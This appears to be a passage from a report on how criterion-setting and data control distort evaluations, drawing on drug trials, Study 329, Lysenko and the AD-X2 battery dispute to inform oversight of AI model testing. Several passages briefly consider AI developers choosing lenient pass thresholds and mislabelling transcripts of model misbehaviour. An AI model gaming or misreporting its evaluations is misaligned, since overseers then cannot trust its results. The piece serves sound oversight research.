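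The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones and had more confidence in the good ones. But they also gave lower ratings when a company was named as the funder. Compared with naming no funder, this cut the odds of calling a trial highly rigorous by 37%, the odds of having confidence in its results by 29%, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. A 37% cut in the odds would lower an even chance to about 39%. The gaps were wider when company funding was compared with NIH funding.

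The discount was about the same for strong and weak trials, according to Kesselheim's comments in Medical Xpress (2012). This worried the researchers, who thought credibility should depend mainly on rigour (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). A large, blinded trial is harder for a company to influence than a small, unblinded one, so there is a case for discounting it less.

The surgeon David Gorski, writing on the blog Science-Based Medicine, partly sympathised with this view but pointed out that selective reporting can taint even the best-designed trial. I think his point makes an equal discount defensible. An abstract can show that a trial was blinded, but not that the company ran four others and left them unpublished. Because the drugs were fictional, the experiment can't establish how much scepticism would have been right.

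The effect may also not be general. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, which tested 393 Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding lowered the average credibility rating of abstracts by only 0.12 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same psychiatrists rated abstracts with positive results 0.81 points less credible than those with negative results. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the physicians in the American study knew it was about funding disclosure. This may have made some of them more sceptical than usual, which could help explain the stronger result.

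### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reforms relied on re-measurement, which is much harder to copy in AI. The law fixed the pollution limits, and the auditors and the colleges used the same standard procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results if they use different harnesses or scoring rules, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. If an evaluator's pay depended on matching a second evaluator, it could lose money for bringing out a dangerous ability the other had missed. The two would have to agree on elicitation and scoring before their pay could be tied to matching results.

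AI models should be easier to re-measure in one respect, because a developer can keep an unchanged copy for someone else to test, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But an AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission, while the colleges could visit a plant unannounced.

Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might assign experts on covert behaviour to run biology tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to embedded evaluators, who have to understand a developer's internal systems.

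The forensic experiment is in some ways a closer match for AI evaluation, since it involved trained professionals on flat fees. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. That was also true of Murrie's experts, but their scores still favoured the side they thought had hired them. If AI evaluators behave the same way, the bias should be largest where a criterion requires the most judgement, such as whether a cyber attack counts as "novel". AI evaluators who publish under their own names may be more careful, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on them.

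The physicians' scepticism is harder to apply to AI evaluations. They were told that academics had written the abstracts, so the closest parallel is a developer paying an outside evaluator, rather than a developer testing its own model. The abstracts also gave enough detail for readers to judge a trial's rigour. System cards often contain less detail, so their readers might reasonably give more weight to who paid for the evaluation.

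None of these experiments varied who set the pass criterion. An auditor in Gujarat had to report a false number to make a dirty plant look compliant, because the plant could not change the limit. A developer that writes its own criterion can pass with accurate numbers by choosing a more lenient threshold.

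## What clinical trials show about fixing criteria in advance and sharing data

Clinical trials have a close equivalent of the pass criterion, called the primary outcome. Researchers measure many things about their patients and name one or two that will decide whether the treatment worked. Since about 2000, US law and the leading medical journals have pushed researchers to enter that choice in a public registry. This lets outsiders compare what researchers planned to measure with what they reported, and drug regulators' files allow a similar comparison for some older trials. Most of these data are observational, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment, but they cover thousands of trials, and much of the research deals directly with the choice of criterion.

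### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

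Much else changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for why fewer later trials found a benefit. A benefit is harder to find when a new drug is compared with an effective older one instead of a placebo, but about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%). A shortage of promising new drugs also seems an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. Kaplan and Irvin accept that better routine care may have left less room for new treatments to help. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. If the NHLBI's greater involvement explains the difference, the cause was a change in who controlled the trials rather than registration itself.

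The outcomes being measured also changed. By a rough count from the paper's tables, about half of the earlier trials, but only about four of the later ones, judged success by something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing any heart attacks. This change doesn't explain the fall in trials showing a benefit, because among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, about 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones.

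Another weakness is that 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so those researchers must have registered after they had started. Late registration can still stop a team from switching outcomes when it writes up the results, but it can't prove that the team chose them before any data came in.

The most convincing evidence comes from within the later trials. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have picked their main measure afterwards, almost half of the trials might have been reported as successes. This comparison holds the drugs, patients and quality of care constant and varies only the criterion. It shows how much scope there was to choose a favourable outcome, but not that the earlier researchers did so. I think registration probably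 contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but the size of the fall doesn't measure registration's effect. Kaplan and Irvin also say that their design can't establish the cause.

### Outcomes that changed despite registration

Registration does little good if nobody compares the registry with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 against a protocol dated before the trial began, or against the registry entry if no such protocol was public. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that asks authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The team counted an outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

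Even so, 58 of the 67 trials fell short, and the team sent the journals a correction letter for each. Trial authors correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. In 13 trials (19%), at least one planned primary outcome did not appear anywhere. Authors also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
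|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space to print every outcome. It also suggested that readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* complained that the letters were repetitive and gave too little detail. The team added detail to its later letters, but *JAMA* did not publish those either. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print its letters, and its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been reported correctly. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial.

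*Annals* objected that registry entries were often vague or out of date and said that it relied mainly on protocols. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One trial's authors had promised to share theirs on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

The *Annals* editors' more substantial point was that planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong". This resembles the argument that AI developers should weigh the evidence as a whole. But CONSORT already lets authors change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. An AI developer that found a flaw in its criterion during testing could do the same.

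COMPare measured how often reports departed from plans, not how often the departures misled anyone, and many were probably harmless. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier research, which found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers had checked. The COMPare team also judged its own disputes with journal editors. But it posted its coding sheet for every trial online, and it learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

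### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A registry also shows outsiders which trials exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had such a list for new drugs long before the public did, because companies registered trials with the agency if they planned to use them to support an application. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with medical journals in 2008, and returned to the subject in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

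The 2008 comparison covered 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 trials had unpublished results, so 22 of these were among the 36 trials without a positive result. This means 97% of the positive trials were published, compared with 39% of the others. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, the drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in all the trials that companies had submitted.

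Unpublished trials were only part of the cause. The companies had published results from every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) and a controlled-release form of paroxetine, yet the measured effects were still 10% and 11% smaller in the FDA's data. Selective reporting of analyses in some journal articles probably accounts for much of this gap. The largest reductions were 39% for mirtazapine and 41% for nefazodone. Every drug kept some of its apparent effect, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit.

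A trial can also be public but hard to find. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* followed up the same 74 trials and found that 32 had no article of their own. Nine of these were unpublished, and the other 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials. One of the 23 appeared in 44 such articles and another in 36. Readers could find the individual result on the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo, for just 22% of the 23. An AI developer could similarly report an average over many tests and leave out the individual scores.

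The comparison does not show who was responsible. Companies may have held results back, academics may not have written them up, and editors may have turned them down.

### Trials that companies pay for

Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, has repeatedly compared industry-sponsored studies with others. An early version of its review, which combined 48 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to find that a drug or device worked and to reach a favourable conclusion, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. A 2017 update by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers and more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that its results were similar to those of earlier reviews. Lundh and colleagues also concluded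 that standard checks of trial quality, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, do not explain the difference.

This would make sense if much of the advantage came from a trial's design. A company could compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or choose an outcome that its drug was likely to improve, and still run the trial impeccably. This is the prosecutor's strategy from the theory of persuasion. But a company also has good reason to fund trials of drugs that already look promising. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that companies may design trials to demonstrate that a drug works, while the NHLBI funds trials where the answer is in doubt. A gap in success rates therefore reflects both bias and a sensible choice of what to test.

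*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 (80%) with both industry and other funding. These rates may be high partly because researchers tend to cite successful trials. The NHLBI trials suggest that industry money alone doesn't guarantee a favourable result. Companies contributed funds or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those found no benefit. A public institute was involved in most of them, and the researchers had registered a primary outcome for all of them.

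Sponsors usually control the data too. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*. Only one had its data entered by academics without the sponsor or a contractor taking part. Only five of the 409 highly cited trials had data readily available to others.

### Study 329

Study 329 is unusual because outsiders eventually obtained both the original criterion and the patients' records. The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial in the 1990s to test the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents with major depression. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his colleagues published a paper concluding that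 paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

The company's protocol had named two primary outcomes, both based on a standard depression scale. One was the average fall in patients' scores, and the other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or to 8 or below. Under the protocol, a difference of 4 points from placebo counted as large enough to matter clinically.

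Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to this protocol. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was well short of 4, and chance could easily explain it. Response rates of 67% and 55% also did not differ significantly. Neither drug beat placebo on any secondary outcome in the protocol.

The 2001 paper could still report success because it included four outcomes that were not in the protocol, the only ones on which paroxetine did significantly better than the placebo. The company's internal report had compared each of the two drugs with the placebo on 28 measures, in two versions of the data that treated missing scores differently, which makes 112 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, five or six of these would on average be significant by chance even if neither drug had any effect.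 According to the internal report, the four outcomes came from an analysis plan that the company drew up about two months before it learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and never received any. A dated entry in a public registry would have shown whether the company chose the outcomes before it learned who had taken which drug.

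The reanalysis also changed the picture of the drug's harms.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had recorded most suicidal events as "emotional lability". Keller and colleagues also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, so a common problem could go unreported if the company had split it among several labels. They combined psychiatric side effects with headaches and dizziness, and because headaches and dizziness were common in all three groups, this hid the difference in psychiatric effects between the groups. Le Noury and colleagues returned to the doctors' original wording and included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. They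 counted 481 adverse events of all kinds on paroxetine, compared with 338 in the internal report and 265 in the 2001 paper.

They then checked the forms doctors had filled in for 93 of the patients and found another 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the company's listings. GSK had supplied about 77,000 pages of these forms, but only through a remote computer screen that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Reviewing a third of them took about a thousand hours.

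The new figures for harms are less certain than those for benefits. The reanalysts mostly chose the forms of patients who had dropped out, so the 23 extra events can't be scaled up to the whole trial. They also accept that others might classify a few of the suicidal events differently. One had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and another had worked for a law firm suing the company over Study 329. Given the experiment on forensic experts, these ties are a reason for caution. The reanalysts tried to limit bias by coding events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and they published their data so that others could check the results. GSK denied that the 2001 paper was false or misleading.

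In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal did not attach its first warning to the Study 329 paper until September 2025, about three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). When a judge dismissed the case in March 2026, the journal had still not finished reviewing the paper (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

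### Control of the criterion and control of the data

In Study 329, these two kinds of control distorted different conclusions. Le Noury and colleagues recalculated the company's figures for the drug's benefits and found no discrepancies. The false claim that the drug worked came from changing which outcomes were used to judge it. Outsiders needed only the original protocol and the company's internal report to correct that claim.

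Those documents weren't enough to check the harms. The protocol had no pass criterion for side effects and did not say which coding system to use. The count of suicidal events depended on what staff copied from the forms, how they labelled it and which categories they combined. Preregistering the primary outcome would still have left these choices to the company.

AI developers make both kinds of claim. If a developer says that a model falls below a capability threshold, outsiders can check whether the criterion was switched if they have the complete scores and a dated record of the threshold and scoring rule. A claim that a model rarely misbehaves is more like a claim about side effects, because someone has to decide what counts as misbehaviour and sort many transcripts into categories, as OpenAI did automatically with GPT-5.6 Sol's replies. Outsiders can't tell from the totals whether a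 serious incident was given a mild label, so they have to read the transcripts. The terms of access then matter a lot. GSK shared its records, but in a form so awkward that two thirds of the patients' forms went unchecked.

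## When officials decided what counted as success in science

Government officials can want a particular answer even though the state has no product to sell. Companies can bend results by choosing the criterion or holding the records, and giving both powers to the state would let officials do the same. Soviet leaders backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko for about thirty years, although his best-known crop treatment had done little for yields in controlled trials. In 1953, a US cabinet secretary forced out the head of a government laboratory that had found a battery additive useless, but had to reinstate him within months.

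### Vernalisation and the farm questionnaires

Winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn. Seed sown in spring usually grows leaves but no grain, unless the farmer first soaks it until it begins to germinate and then keeps it cold for several weeks. This treatment is called vernalisation. Some farmers had known of it since the 1800s, and the botanist Gustav Gassner had discussed it in detail by 1918. Lysenko, who came from a Ukrainian peasant family, published his own paper on it in 1928 and promoted it as a way to raise harvests across the Soviet Union.

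Nobody disputed that chilling seed can change when wheat flowers, but it was an open question whether the treatment gave farms more grain. Collective farms mostly used it on spring wheat, which doesn't need the cold, to try to make the plants ripen before the summer drought.

The Soviet authorities badly wanted vernalisation to raise yields. Severe winters had killed much of the autumn-sown wheat, Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms, and the famine of 1932 and 1933 followed. Breeding a better variety takes many years, but a farm could soak its seed before the next sowing. The Ukrainian agriculture ministry brought Lysenko to Odessa in 1929 to run a vernalisation laboratory. In 1931 two official conferences passed resolutions supporting his work, although his claims about yields then rested on plantings of a few hectares.

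Lysenko sent questionnaires to collective farms and claimed from the answers that vernalisation raised wheat yields by 15%. A fair test would have compared the weight of grain from treated and untreated seed, sown in neighbouring strips and given the same care. A farm might have put the treated seed on its better land, or not returned the form if the soaked seed had gone mouldy. The people filling in the forms also worked for a state that had already endorsed the method and could treat a failed campaign as sabotage.

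Missing forms alone could produce an apparent gain of that size. Suppose vernalisation does nothing, but differences in soil make the treated field yield 15% more on 50 farms and 15% less on another 50, so the average difference is zero. If only the farms with gains reply, and all of them reply truthfully, the questionnaires will show an increase of 15%.

### State trials that gave a different answer

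The Soviet state also had better data, from a network of stations that grew crop varieties side by side under the same conditions. In 1936 the plant breeders Pyotr Konstantinov and Pyotr Lisitsyn and the Bulgarian geneticist Doncho Kostov used results from these trials to criticise Lysenko's claims in print. Vernalised wheat in the trials had yielded, on average, about the same as untreated wheat.

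Both sets of figures came from state bodies, so the dispute was within the government. Political leaders could choose between two official measures of success.

Lysenko responded by warning that people who clung to such data would be swept aside along with it, rather than by running a better trial. He had already declared that mathematics had no place in biology, after Nikolai Maximov, an expert on how temperature affects plants, confronted him over errors in his work. He later wrote that biologists like him "do not take the slightest interest in mathematical calculations". He also rejected control groups. Without controls or statistics, nobody could separate the effect of a treatment from the effects of soil and weather, so the main evidence was farm reports and officials' approval.

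That approval came from Stalin, who stood up to applaud in 1935 when Lysenko gave a speech comparing his scientific opponents to peasants who resisted collectivisation. In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, the country's main body for farm research. Geneticists could still argue with him in public in 1939, at a conference run by a philosophical journal. Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov's *Genetics in the Soviet Union* translates three of the speeches. The journal had a philosopher, Mark Mitin, assess the speakers, and he sharply criticised the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had encouraged Lysenko early in Lysenko's career. The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and he died in prison.

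Official figures credited Lysenko with raising millet yields from 200 or 300 kilograms per hectare to 1,500. In October 1947 he promised Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when the most productive wheat could reach about 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions.

Some Party officials doubted Lysenko. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who dealt with scientists' complaints about him, criticised him in a lecture. Marxistarkiv's *Stalin och Lysenko*, a Swedish text by the biologist Zhores Medvedev, quotes a participant's recollection of the meeting where Stalin responded. Stalin excused Zhdanov as young and inexperienced, blamed two senior officials, and said the Party had to support Lysenko and crush the "Morganists", followers of the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan.

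The agricultural academy then met from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had approved the session in advance, and Lysenko told the delegates that the Party's Central Committee had examined and endorsed his report. Three of the eight scientists who had defended genetics at the session immediately recanted. On 23 August the education ministry gave universities two months to clear opponents of the new doctrine out of their biology departments. Officials also ordered laboratories to destroy their stocks of fruit flies, the standard animal for genetics experiments. By then, a sceptic might have lacked both the post and the flies needed to repeat an experiment. More than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or their freedom in the campaign as a whole.

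### The 1955 letter and the 1965 inspection

Open criticism became less dangerous after Stalin died in 1953. In October 1955, about 300 scientists signed a letter to the Party leadership describing the damage Lysenko had done to Soviet biology and agriculture. It is now known as the Letter of Three Hundred. Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, also came to trust him, and Lysenko got the post back in 1961.

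Lysenko's reputation by then depended partly on his experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, outside Moscow, where his own staff produced the results. He crossed bulls from the Jersey breed, known for rich milk, with larger cows that gave more milk. His best-known claim from the farm was that the offspring would reliably pass on the higher fat content.

Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. In 1965 the Academy of Sciences, which was separate from the agricultural academy and more prestigious, sent a commission to examine the farm's records. The commission found that the cows had given less milk as its fat content rose, so the percentage of fat was a misleading measure of success. It also found that the farm had better resources than ordinary farms, which could explain its good harvests without Lysenko's methods, and that its fertiliser trials lacked adequate comparisons. The Academy published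 these findings, and Lysenko lost his post as head of its Institute of Genetics.

The commission reanalyzed existing milk records and needed no new biology. Anyone with access to them could have compared fat content with the amount of milk at any time in the previous decade. As with Study 329, the records existed for years before anyone who doubted the conclusion could read them.

### Terror, ideology or the wrong measure of success

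Historians disagree about how much of this came from control over the measure of success. David Joravsky attributed it mainly to political bosses who demanded practical results during a farming crisis, and less to Marxist theory. Valery Soyfer, a geneticist who emigrated from the Soviet Union, put more emphasis on Lysenko's dishonesty and on the dictatorship itself, including Stalin's patronage and the fear it created.

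Nils Roll-Hansen focused more on why Lysenko seemed credible. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of his book, describes a Party that wanted science to serve progress but took an increasingly narrow view of what counted as progress. Lysenko seemed to unite theory with practice, and he exploited doubts about genetics that many biologists outside the Soviet Union shared. His position stayed strong even as the evidence for practical benefits grew weaker.

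*Lysenko Case*, an encyclopedia article, gives ideology a larger role. Stalin was trying to remake society by force of will, and Lysenko offered to do the same to plants. Genetics, by contrast, attributed inherited change to random mutations that nobody could direct. Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, cautions that the affair was less typical of the relationship between science and ideology than people often assume.

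The demand for quick results explains Lysenko's rise well, but it can't by itself explain why he survived the 1936 critique, since leaders who wanted grain should have cared that the trials showed no gain. Officials could ignore those trials because they had accepted a different kind of evidence. But control of the criterion wasn't enough to silence Lysenko's critics, who published good data in 1936 and were silenced only by arrests and dismissals.

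The years after Stalin's death in 1953 are probably the best evidence that control of the data mattered separately from terror. About 300 people were able to sign a letter against Lysenko, yet he stayed influential for another nine years. His claims about the farm collapsed soon after outsiders examined its records, but that inspection followed Khrushchev's fall and might have changed little without it.

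Nuclear physicists offer a rough comparison. They lived under the same dictatorship and official philosophy, but they were among the few people who could oppose Lysenko under Stalin without being punished. The state needed them to build a bomb, and favourable reports could not substitute for one that worked. Lysenko also did not fully control plant science. The wheat breeder Pavel Lukyanenko, for example, continued his research throughout Lysenko's years in power.

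### A battery additive with satisfied customers

In 1947 Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a powder, later called AD-X2, that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the parent body of CAISI, was the federal laboratory responsible for judging such claims. It had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. It did much of this testing for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which policed misleading advertising, and for the Post Office, which could block mail to fraudulent businesses.

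The fullest account is *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter in NIST's history of itself. NIST is not a neutral judge of its own past disputes, but the chapter draws on Senate hearings and archives and includes several facts that embarrass the Bureau.

The Bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was a mixture of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, the main ingredients of several additives they had already rejected. Yet many customers were pleased with it, including some experienced battery technicians. When a discharged battery stands for a long time, hard crystals of lead sulphate build up on its plates and keep it from charging properly. Slow charging, with some discharging in between, can often restore it. Ritchie instructed customers to charge their batteries slowly, so a customer could revive a dead battery this way and credit the powder. Like the Soviet farms, these customers had no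 untreated control, though nobody was pressing them to exaggerate.

Ritchie maintained that the Bureau had never tested his product properly. In the second half of 1951, 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the Bureau on behalf of his distributors. Allen Astin, the physicist who had just taken over as acting director, hoped to settle the dispute in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure:

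1. Ritchie supplied the method, and he and the Bureau's staff discussed changes to it.
2. The staff put AD-X2 in half of the batteries, chosen at random, and left the rest untreated.
3. Only Astin knew which batteries contained the powder, so the scientists taking the measurements couldn't favour either group.
4. A panel that included Ritchie's own people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries.

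The measurements showed no benefit, and the panel couldn't tell the two sets of plates apart. Astin had written to Ritchie beforehand that he would expect him to accept such a result. Ritchie refused because of a dispute over acid. His procedure called for replacing some of the acid with water whenever it became too dense. The Bureau objected that the powder made the acid denser, so the staff might dilute only the treated batteries and spoil the comparison. Astin believed that they had agreed on a higher density limit a few days before the test, but nobody had written it down. Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation" and complained of nine others. A complete written protocol would have made the complaint about acid much harder to sustain, but Ritchie might still have rejected the result because of his other complaints.

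### Two laboratories that seemed to disagree

A staff member of the Senate's small business committee then arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run tests. In December 1952 the committee issued a press release about the tests, with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist whom Ritchie had hired as a consultant and whom the committee now described as its own consultant. Laidler wrote that the MIT work demonstrated "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable.

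The MIT report did not reach that conclusion. It said that the powder affected how a battery behaved, and it made no recommendation about commercial value. One member of the team added that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use, a comment that the press release left out. The tested party changed none of the measurements, but its consultant wrote the conclusion drawn from them.

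The Bureau tried to reproduce MIT's findings. It had asked for the procedures several times during the autumn but received them only after MIT had finished its report. Until then, the dispute had looked like one famous laboratory's word against another's. The Bureau could confirm only one of the eight effects, that treated batteries formed smaller bubbles while charging. Even this appeared only with very dilute acid, of the kind found in a nearly flat battery. An ordinary mixture of the two salts behaved in the same way, which counted against Laidler's suggestion that an unidentified impurity made AD-X2 special.

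### The Secretary's criterion

Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became Secretary of Commerce when the Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953, which put him in charge of the Bureau. The Post Office found against Ritchie and issued an order stopping his mail on 24 February. It suspended the order three days later, after Weeks intervened.

On 24 March, Assistant Secretary Craig Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that he was not a man of science, but that the Bureau had not been objective enough "because they discount entirely the play of the market place". The American Institute of Physics reported in May 1953 that Weeks also cited field tests by a private company and believed that MIT's work made them more credible. He also gave the example of a company of which he was a director. It had paid $1,300 to replace a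 worn-out battery, but people working with AD-X2 then revived the old one, which was still running 13 months later.

Weeks had a fair complaint about the Bureau's power. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last, after the Bureau published a circular condemning additives of this type. The Bureau had also broken its own policy by letting a private body, the National Better Business Bureau, name AD-X2 in print as ineffective. But these were reasons for a fairer hearing or an independent check, since sales could show only that people wanted the powder and not whether it helped a battery.

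The department also took control of the evidence. Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from sending out information on battery additives, and the department's head of publications told the Bureau to burn its copies of the circular. They settled on locking the copies away instead, and the head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data so that it would survive. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, states that only the Department of Commerce could release it to the public.

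### How Astin got his job back

A syndicated column on Astin's dismissal appeared in the *Washington Post* and about 300 other papers on 31 March, the day Weeks testified. Until then, much of the press had treated Ritchie as a small businessman bullied by the government. Coverage now turned in Astin's favour, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). The historian Joseph Martin writes in *Acid Test* that censures by dozens of scientific organisations forced Weeks to back down.

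The Bureau's staff also had leverage. Nearly 400 of them threatened to leave, and the threat was believable because many had better-paid offers from industry. NIST believes their departure would have doomed several programmes of national and military importance. The Bureau's head of weapons research warned that losing people would set back the country's guided missile programme.

Two outside bodies turned this pressure into a decision. By law, a Visiting Committee of senior scientists reviewed the Bureau every year. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences, a body of elected scientists that advises the government, to examine the battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks needed a review that people would trust, so on 17 April, 24 days after demanding Astin's resignation, he announced that Astin would remain temporarily.

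The Senate committee heard both sides in June. Most witnesses supported AD-X2, but Harold Weber, who had led the MIT work, testified that nobody could draw a conclusion about its commercial usefulness from his experiments. Weeks asked the Visiting Committee to suggest candidates for director, and it unanimously recommended Astin. Weeks reinstated him in August.

The Academy's committee, which included two leading statisticians, reported on 30 October. It found that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that the evidence supported the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953).

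This vindicated the tests, but the powder stayed on the market. The Post Office had cancelled its fraud order in August, citing conflicting scientific testimony and a lack of proof that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. In 1955, after 103 hearing sessions, an FTC examiner ruled for him, finding that customers' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence. The full commission dismissed the case the next year. Ritchie lost only in 1960, after he began advertising AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government. APS News notes that Weeks never officially accepted that the Bureau had been right.

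### Why one correction took months and the other decades

| | Lysenko | AD-X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criterion | Lysenko and his political backers, who preferred farm reports to controlled trials | The Bureau's scientists, until Weeks argued that the market's verdict should count |
| Who held the data | State trial stations, collective farms and Lysenko's own staff | The Bureau, whose publications the Commerce Department locked away; MIT and the armed forces had their own results |
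| Who could repeat the test | Trial stations in the 1930s, and very few open opponents after 1948 | Any competent laboratory that bought the powder and enough batteries |
| Time to correction | 29 years, from the 1936 critique to the 1965 inspection | About seven months, from the demand for Astin's resignation to the Academy's report |

The table makes the American case look a little better than it was, because Ritchie's dispute with the Bureau had been running since 1948. The two cases also differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one institution. A Soviet scientist who protested in 1940 risked prison, whereas Weeks had promised Astin another government job at the same grade. A battery test takes weeks, and a test of a farming method takes at least a season.

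Weeks controlled the Bureau's director and its publications, but he still could not get his criterion accepted. Competent people outside his department had their own data and were free to criticize his decision and refuse to endorse it. Lysenko's opponents also had independent data in 1936, but the state employed them, owned the journals and ran the courts. The American outcome also depended on circumstances that another laboratory might lack. A mass resignation would have worried the government much less if the Bureau had tested only consumer products and done no missile work.

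The term "government control" covers both the Bureau's scientists and the politician who overruled them. In 1953, Weeks set up a second committee to review the Bureau's functions. It tried to separate the two roles by recommending that the Secretary take primary responsibility for policy on commercial product tests and leave the technical work to the Bureau's director. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products altogether.

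## When makers judged the safety of their own machines

In the battery dispute, the people who tested the product had no part in making it. That separation is harder to keep with complicated machines, because the maker's engineers usually understand them best and regulators rely on those engineers for much of the checking. NASA both ran the space shuttle and judged whether it was safe to fly. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's staff approve much of the 737 MAX. Volkswagen had to meet a pollution limit set by law, but it knew exactly how officials would measure its cars.

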